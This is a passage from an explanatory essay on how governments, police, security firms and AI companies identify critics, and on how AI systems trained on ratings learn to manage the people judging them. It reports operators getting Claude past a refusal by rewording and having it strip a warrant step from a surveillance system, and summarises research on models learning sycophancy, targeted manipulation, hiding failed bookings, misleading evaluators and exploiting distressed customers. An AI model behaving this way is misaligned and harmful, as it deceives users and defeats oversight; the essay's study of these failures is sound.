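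A map like Whole Foods' is harder to classify. Calculating a risk from turnover and local poverty is not obviously surveillance, but collecting reports on who attended a union meeting could be. Punishing the organisers would be illegal however the company found them. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed treating some intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively unlawful. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, which ended the plan to extend the older rules to new technology but left those rules in place.

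The act does not cover supervisors or federal employees. EPA staff must rely on the First Amendment and civil service law, which forbids penalising them for partisan reasons, as an employment lawyer explained in Ivanova's *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025). They also had a union contract until the agency ended it under an order from Trump. *EPA union sues management over contract termination* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the union sued in September 2026, alleging that the EPA ended the contract partly to make it easier to discipline the people who signed the letter.

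## How governments and security firms identify critics

A government can collect public posts from anyone, while an employer can read only the messages on its own systems. A government can also impose much harsher punishments than firing. Some of the most detailed recent evidence of how officials identify critics comes from AI companies' reports on government misuse of their products. In the United States, police and private security firms have also begun to monitor people who oppose AI.

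### From a post to a file

In a threat report published in September 2026, Anthropic described surveillance operations it had found among Claude's users between January and July. It banned the accounts in every case. Most of the operators worked for governments or their contractors, mainly in China, Iran and Mali. No single case shows every step from a post to a punishment, but together the cases show most of them.

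An operator first has to collect posts and connect them to people. A unit in the Iranian city of Qom used Claude to build a Firefox extension that gathered the identities of social media users in bulk. The extension was disguised as a tool for prayer times. A Chinese operator monitored more than 100 WhatsApp groups for information about people in Syria who belong to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang in western China. The operator used other software to extract the messages and Claude to turn them into profiles.

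In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time from people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each. The system then produced briefings in formal Arabic that broke sentiment down by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the company had infiltrated or hacked anyone it had profiled.

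A model's confidence rating may differ from how often the model is right. A database of critics could list a student as an opponent, with a high confidence rating, because the student quoted an opposition slogan to mock it.

Other operators ranked what people wrote. A Chinese contractor, probably working for government clients, told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" and gave it 15 to more than 30 articles a day. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official language, for instance putting scare quotes around "human rights violations". Some of its briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. Political sensitivity measures how awkward an item is for the government, so a true report of abuse could easily score higher than a false one.

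An Iranian unit chose whom to watch by using Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and the connections between their authors, and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The organisation behind the unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That organisation and the Qom unit both entered what they collected into a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". Anthropic does not report what officials did to the people behind the 39 accounts.

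Claude gave the most explicit recommendations to a police academy student in China. It first refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. After the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Officers were to stop some of them from petitioning, summon others for coercive interviews, or monitor their movements and communications.

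Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes the sensitivity scores and the "control" list as two steps of one process. In Anthropic's detailed account, different operators were responsible for the scores and the list, and nothing shows that a high score put any of the ten people on the list.

### What AI changed

AI has mainly reduced the number of people needed for surveillance. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required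 a warrant. A Chinese operator looking for informants among Uyghurs in Syria knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases largely support this, since governments were targeting Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian exiles long before language models existed.

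Lower costs could still change whom governments keep files on. A government with few analysts has to concentrate on prominent opponents, but the ten people named for "control" were private citizens. Anthropic gives no figures on whom these offices investigated before they had AI, so its report can't show whether they now investigate a wider range of people.

A large staff also limits what a government can do, because employees can refuse. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) notes that in East Germany one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to full-time secret police. The essay argues that AI could give a government a bureaucracy loyal to whoever controls the models' training or instructions. Such a bureaucracy would lack obstacles like the psychiatrists in Tashkent who found General Grigorenko sane.

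Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas, and it refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. But it helped the same units with much of their surveillance software, probably because a request for a browser extension looks ordinary. In one of the Chinese cases, it complied over many sessions.

When a model refuses a request, the user can reword it in seconds or switch to another model. Klein said that some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. Banning the consultant did not shut down the Malian system because it already runs on local models. These operators also did not need the most powerful AI. Axios reports that every surveillance case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than Anthropic's newer Fable or Mythos models.

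### What happens to the people identified

OpenAI has found similar projects among ChatGPT's users, many of them still proposals or sales pitches. *Operation “Peer Review”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes users, probably in China, who wrote promotional material for a tool that searched foreign social media for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They claimed to have sent their findings to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. One of them asked ChatGPT to debug code that mostly ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

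OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) also describes a user who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of journeys by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The user did not define "high-risk", so nobody could say which warnings were false positives, and a traveller would have nothing specific to disprove. Another user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information, without the organisers' names.

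OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used these tools, and it calls its evidence a limited snapshot. Anthropic's cases call for the same caution, because each company sees only what people do with its own product and has an interest in showing that it catches misuse.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. One described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Others discussed making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. The user also wrote that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States,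 that their public statements had broken the law.

Some of the tactics exploited platforms' moderation. The user claimed that operators posted abuse under the dissident Hui Bo's tweets until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports against his replies. A moderation system that scores each message in isolation is vulnerable to this because it scores the angry reply without considering the provocation. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, but OpenAI could not confirm why.

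The user wrote that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Officials have a reason to exaggerate when they report to their superiors, but these reports also included failures. Of more than 50,000 posts that one unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. Posting hostile messages in bulk seems to have achieved much less than the user claimed direct pressure on individuals did.

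### Why a government may tolerate complaints but not organising

A government that looks for critics may not want to silence all of them. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them. The researchers then checked which posts disappeared.

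King and colleagues found that Chinese censors concentrated on posts that could help bring people together to act, including posts that supported the government. Posts with harsh, even vitriolic, criticism of the state, its leaders or its policies were no more likely to disappear than other posts. When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged, and so did censorship of those posts. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that King attributes the surge in censorship to the potential for protests after the arrest.

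By deleting invitations to meet but leaving complaints online, a government can keep learning from the complaints while removing much of the pressure behind them, as with Hirschman's safety valve. National leaders can learn from complaints which policies are failing and which local officials are corrupt, information those officials have strong reason to hide. One person's complaint is easy to ignore, but a thousand people who know that they share it and where they can meet are much harder to ignore, even if each of them writes politely.

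Later researchers have questioned how far the tolerance extends. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the finding by looking at official consultations, in which the government invites comments on its plans. Censors are likely to leave up criticism that officials asked for, so data that include a lot of it can make the state look more tolerant of criticism in general than it is. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, contrasts King and colleagues' conclusion with research that found the party tends to ban news that "directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". Both findings could be true, since a news report reaches far more people than most posts, and a government could tolerate an angry comment about a scandal while banning the article that revealed it.

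A post that stays online may still have consequences for its author. King and colleagues measured whether posts disappeared, but not whether the police visited the people who wrote them. A state that scores posts and keeps files on their authors could frighten people out of organising while deleting very little.

Anthropic's Chinese cases partly fit the theory. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. These requests fit because they concern people who meet. But the operators also looked for citizens who were likely to file official grievances, so that the authorities could intercept them first. These petitions go through the state's own complaint channel, and a government that needs information should welcome them. Local officials may see them differently,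 because their superiors can learn of local wrongdoing from petitions that reach Beijing.

### "Anti-tech extremism" in the United States

In May 2026 Wired reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into ...*, the documents show agencies responding to the backlash against AI by turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists". OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the story as a hazard because it concerns possible violence rather than actual harm.

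The term covers a real possibility, since someone who hates technology could attack a laboratory, but it is hard to decide which critics it describes. One police report uses the phrase "paranoid views regarding AI", which describes a person's state of mind and not anything she has done or plans to do. The wording recalls the Soviet practice of treating opinions as symptoms of mental illness. Some dangerous people do have paranoid beliefs, but many AI researchers also fear that AI could escape human control, and an officer with no training in psychiatry or AI would struggle to tell a delusion from a mainstream worry.

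A bulletin from Philadelphia shows in more detail how police infer danger from criticism. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the city's police department, wrote it in December 2025 and sent it to other agencies. The centre wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. *The Intercept* published the bulletin on 1 June 2026, and *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes its contents.

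The bulletin's evidence was thin. It acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any data centre near Philadelphia, and listed three proposed sites that might attract protests. Its examples of worrying posts included a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Other posts were more serious. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could ...* (2026) reports that some users discussed ways to disrupt data centres, and said they wanted to burn them down or visit them carrying explosives.

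The bulletin put posts about explosives, which police have good reason to read, alongside ordinary opposition. It predicted "significant pushback" that could include vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and assembly that the constitution protects. According to Sledge and Biddle, it treated such disruptive activity as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. An officer who followed that reasoning would become more suspicious of a neighbourhood group as its lawful protests grew larger.

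Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, would not discuss the bulletin but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments draw on public information and are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin another attempt to demonise community opposition. The newspaper could not independently verify the document, though the police did not deny it was theirs.

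The bulletin doesn't show that anyone investigated, questioned or arrested a critic because of it, or that police used AI to find the posts. It cites news articles, a journal article and Department of Homeland Security reports, so officers may have taken some of the posts from other agencies. It states only "medium confidence" that data centres in the region faced physical or cyber threats, but an officer elsewhere who reads it quickly may remember the threat and forget the qualification.

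### Threats, arrests and fake critics

Some opponents of AI infrastructure have gone beyond protest. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) report that local officials have received threats as opposition to data centres grows, and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. The threats and the arrests are different kinds of evidence. Someone who threatens a councillor over a planning vote may drive her out of public life, which deprives voters of the representative they chose. Police can arrest a resident at a meeting because she attacked someone or only because she refused to stop speaking.

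Security teams at AI companies also face specific threats. In August 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that a man had told Claude he had bought an AR-15 semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told the newspaper that he had been joking. A security team reading such a message can't know whether the writer is joking, and if it wrongly assumes he is, Amodei could be killed.

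Most of the people flagged will be harmless, as in any search for a rare event, because millions of Americans dislike AI and very few of them would attack anyone. A threat that names a weapon and a person is a far more useful signal than hostility to data centres, which hardly narrows the search.

Foreign influence gives officials another reason to suspect critics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. A private Chinese company probably ran the accounts for provincial governments. They posted text and images generated with ChatGPT beside links to genuine news articles. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own activity, and most posts attracted little or no engagement.

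OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in data centres, calls them a foundation of American technological leadership in its report, but also states that the campaign exploited existing public concerns. A few ignored posts from fake accounts do not make those concerns foreign or false, and a security analyst would be wrong to cite the campaign as a reason to distrust a local residents' group. The report also describes a separate group of users who asked ChatGPT to design a system to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it.

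### Firms that sell reports on critics

Companies that worry about protests can buy information about them. Daniel Boguslaw of The American Prospect obtained material from several firms that sell it. In March 2025 the intelligence company RANE Network offered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas transmission in the US, a tailored report on hostility to the technology sector. In June 2026 Kroll, a much larger investigations firm, advertised "risk intelligence" to data centre operators, covering subjects such as labour tensions, activism and public controversy.

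Boguslaw writes that these firms sell dossiers on AI's critics, and that their products focus less on the causes of dissent than on the danger it poses to corporate profits. The material he quotes supports the second point better than the first. It describes assessments of public mood and of movements, and he quotes no file on a named individual. The first question in RANE's offer is what has caused the hostility, but the next ones are what role misinformation and conspiracy theories play in it and what companies can do to reduce the risk to themselves. The list doesn't include whether the critics are right about jobs or electricity prices. Boguslaw does not report that the commission bought anything, and RANE did not answer his requests for comment.

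In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts discussed protests by environmental groups, trade unions, workers who had lost their jobs and artists who feared for their copyright. They added that some members of anti-technology and environmental groups had gone on to violent extremism. This is true of many large movements, and it is weak evidence that a particular member, such as an illustrator protesting because a company trained its AI on her drawings, will become violent.

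On 31 July 2026, the online surveillance company Liferaft published "Threats to AI Infrastructure and Executives", a report for which it had analysed thousands of posts for anger at AI executives and opposition to new data centres. Liferaft warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", which it said security professionals watch closely because it reflects how movements organise.

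According to King and colleagues, Chinese censors also reacted less to anger than to signs that people might act together. The consequences are very different, since Liferaft's customers cannot delete posts or detain the people who wrote them. But coordination is a poor measure of danger in a democracy, because campaigners have to coordinate to win a vote or fill a public meeting, while a lone attacker may coordinate with nobody. A company that uses coordination as its warning sign will therefore learn a lot about effective campaigns, which it may also find commercially useful, but less about the people most likely to hurt its staff.

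### Anthropic's own security monitoring

In September 2026, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to track activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. The reporter, Boguslaw, based this on a job advertisement, a podcast interview and the company's statements to other newspapers. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

| Evidence | What it contains | What Boguslaw concludes |
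|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement, August 2026 | A specialist will "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", a list that includes terrorism, crime and activism | Anthropic intends to monitor dissent, even globally |
| Podcast interview, 2025 | The risk-detection company Samdesk warned Anthropic's security staff that a protest had been moved forward, and they took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance | Anthropic tracks protests in real time |
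| Same interview | A security manager wants to move from reacting to threats to predicting and preventing them | Anthropic is adopting a "pre-crime" approach |
| Statement to the Wall Street Journal, July 2026 | Security staff follow "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" | Anthropic watches people before they have committed any crime |

The documents show that Anthropic collects information about protests and keeps records on some individuals. They don't show how many people it follows or whether it follows anyone merely for lawful activism. The advertisement is the most troubling item because it lists activism alongside terrorism without distinguishing peaceful activists from violent ones. A specialist who took it literally could open a file on somebody who hands out leaflets.

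The hotel incident is much easier to defend. The warning gave Anthropic's staff about an hour to change their route, and nobody stopped the protest. The protesters lost the chance to confront the executive in person, but the right to protest doesn't include a right to make a particular person listen.

Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that its process allowed it to "catch escalation patterns early". The newspaper reported that the company was already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents that Anthropic reported to police. That suggests the process can identify people before such incidents. To judge its precision, an outsider would also need to know how many of the people Anthropic tracked were never involved in one.

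Anthropic told the San Francisco police what the man with the rifle had written but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. Boguslaw presents this as pre-crime policing without due process. That description doesn't fit well, since a threat can itself be a crime, and few people would want a company to ignore this one. His objection to withholding the messages is stronger, because whether something is a threat or a bad joke often depends on the exact words and what came before them. Police who can't read the messages must either trust the company's summary or question the man. Anthropic may have been protecting the user's privacy, but a user who has already been reported might well prefer that the police see the whole conversation.

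The company also has an incentive to report too often. It will face blame and perhaps lawsuits if it stays silent about a man who later shoots someone, while a mistaken report mostly hurts an innocent user. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects the pressure to report users to grow as AI companies become more hated, even though the companies know that some of the people they name to police should not be targets.

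Boguslaw contrasts the monitoring with Anthropic's refusal, earlier in 2026, to let the US military use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. The two are compatible if the company watches only for threats to its staff, which is far narrower than watching a population, but harder to reconcile if it follows activists in general. Anthropic's rules forbid its customers from profiling, scoring or building dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. The company could answer much of the criticism by publishing its own criteria for listing people, how long they stay on the list and how they can challenge their inclusion.

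In August Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", because people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to exploit them. Unexplained monitoring of activists is likely to confirm that suspicion.

### Critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in August 2026 that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals already have. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. His unnamed sources say it would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics.

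ARI gives different reasons. It argues that attackers could tamper with AI training data or the AI supply chain, and that a weakness in one model could spread widely because many sectors depend on a handful of models. A designation would let the government choose a lead agency and coordinate the industry's defences. Reducing these technical risks does not require anyone to read what residents write about a data centre.

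But designating data centres as infrastructure can have effects its supporters did not intend. The Philadelphia bulletin described data centres as infrastructure at risk from extremists even though they had no such designation, and it listed protest as a warning sign. If Congress or the president expands information sharing, they could limit it to technical vulnerabilities and specific threats of violence, and explicitly exclude lawful protest. Companies would still learn about a plan to bomb a building but would not receive police reports on neighbours who had tried to stop its construction.

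## AI systems that learn to manage the people who judge them

The police forces, employers and security firms described so far decided to look for critics, but an AI system can start managing discontent without anyone deciding that it should. If a company trains a system to reduce complaints or win good ratings, the system will learn to do whatever has that effect, whether or not it helps anyone.

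### Two ways to halve the complaints

Suppose 100 users encounter a fault and 60 of them complain. If the company repairs the fault for 50 users and the other 50 complain at the same rate, it will receive 30 complaints. It will also receive 30 if it repairs nothing and discourages half of the 60 from complaining, for instance with a longer form.

| | Users who still have the fault | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
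| Do nothing | 100 | 60 |
| Repair 50 faults | 50 | 30 |
| Discourage half the complainers | 100 | 30 |

The number of complaints is the number of users who encounter a fault multiplied by the share of them who complain, so halving either one halves the total. A system rewarded only for fewer complaints will tend to learn to reduce whichever is easier.

This kind of training strengthens whichever variations in a system's behaviour earn more reward. A chatbot that handled the double billing of Ms. C., the AT&T customer, could try thousands of wordings a day but might have no access to the billing system. Without that access, it could never learn that correcting bills reduces complaints, but it might soon learn that asking for the account number a third time also reduces them, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

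Many chatbots learn from approval in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can earn a better score by being better or just by seeming better. The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases a person rather than what is true or useful. Richer feedback helps a little. Developers learn more from a record of what a dissatisfied user objected to, such as those in the WildFeedback collection, than from a thumbs-down, but this feedback still depends on the user noticing that something is wrong.

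### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and had withdrawn it by 29 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A system that learns to please people may therefore encourage their anger at an employer or a sister instead of calming them down, as long as they are happy with the chatbot.

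OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes, including to the chatbot's memory, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, since they can favour agreeable answers, but it gave no separate figure for their effect.

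OpenAI had some warning, because some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reaction, and later called that decision wrong. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it mostly measured whether people liked the model, which is what the new training had rewarded.

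OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then restored the previous version of the model. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle changes.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when a user later regrets following the chatbot's advice, but not when she never finds out the advice was bad.

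### Models that learned whom to manipulate

OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly because the model flattered so many people. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They then ran the retrained model with new simulated users and repeated the cycle until the ratings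 stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk, which then went well | To leave out the dangers |
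| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the model called the plan clever. The booking assistant discouraged complaints in its own way. If a user decides against New York because the chatbot raised doubts about the weather, she never learns that the booking system was broken, so she has nothing to complain about.

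In those tests every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice.

This happens because tailoring responses to each user earns the best ratings. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to good advice and the other two only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets all 100.

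The model received a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red rather than blue. The model learned to tell the two groups apart even faster. When the profiles gave no clue, it used what people said in the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

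Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes wrote that manipulating the user was for her benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so this doesn't prove intent. Still, a developer who reads such reasoning may find harmful advice explained as care for the user.

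### Remedies that partly worked

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

They then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the booking system's errors and that hiding them was deception. GPT-4o-mini still missed much of the steering, perhaps because a remark meant to discourage booking, such as one about the weather, looks harmless by itself.

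This kind of filter removes the suppression that the checker can recognise, but if the rewards stay the same, training can still strengthen any suppression it misses.

### How far simulated users limit the result

No human users took part in this training, and some of the settings were unrealistic. The booking system failed every time, and risky choices turned out well so that the simulated users would reward the advice. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and their results can't establish how often it does. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

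Training on real people in this way would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, probably unethical. Researchers can more easily check whether real users give the kind of ratings assumed in the simulation.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't their own, or to actions that went against their values. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic at the time. Claude sometimes confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them, for example, or wrote messages to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

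The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, because many of these users expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, but not when they fail to notice it, and even to rate some of those conversations more highly.

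This supports the simulation's main assumption, but it doesn't show that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts likely to bring out harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices contained about as many harmful answers as a random selection, so it didn't correct the problem. But it also didn't show the bias found in users' raw ratings, possibly because Anthropic had trained it to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones.

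### Models that exploit a weakness when told to

Newer work shows that many models can already use a customer's weakness against her. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions with two options each. They recorded which option a model recommended, then told it to promote the other one in a part of the prompt that customers don't see. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model had recommended the refund every time, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

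Fourteen of the models followed such instructions, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial trouble to do so. Nine openly available models promoted the company's choice in 54% of their replies, compared with 14% without the instruction. The instruction increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no problem, and by 6.7 points more when customers were anxious than when they were calm. But the models used a customer's admission that she knew little about the subject slightly less often than a claim to know a lot.

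GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so a capable model need not behave this way. *CogManip* (2026) found a related problem in DeepSeek-V3.2, which shifted towards emotional control when instructed to steer users, prolong the conversation or make users more dependent.

These models were following instructions, so neither study shows that they learned manipulation from ratings. But training on ratings would only have to reward a skill they already have, which may be how companion apps came to plead with departing users. Ratings might also fail to expose manipulation. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advice from a chatbot with a hidden goal raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the chatbot as helpful.

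### Convincing the evaluators

Companies also pay people to judge whether answers are correct, and a model could learn to persuade them instead of answering correctly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happened in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with the correct ones before and after RLHF.

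| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They reported arguments that used selective or made-up evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

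Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the reward model was never given the story, so its scores could reflect only how plausible an argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. In about 86–88% of cases, the original researchers had also cut the text given to the model being trained so short that it no longer contained the answer. When the critics corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a commenter in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum discussion, Wen defends the setup as realistic.

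A model that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive, just as a chatbot with no access to the billing system can only try to influence the customer. Models in real products can also lack the information they need, but this limitation makes the story experiments poor evidence about models that have it.

The critics re-examined only one of the story experiments, so the programming result still stands. In the programming experiment, the researchers found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass simple tests, and real evaluators then approved more wrong programs. The critics include Carroll, who also worked on the simulated-user experiments. In a version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they write that they don't dispute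 the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### When an objection is useful information

A system rewarded for fewer complaints loses reward every time somebody objects. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that would instead have a reason to welcome objections.

In their game, the AI aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

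Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

If the AI waits and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

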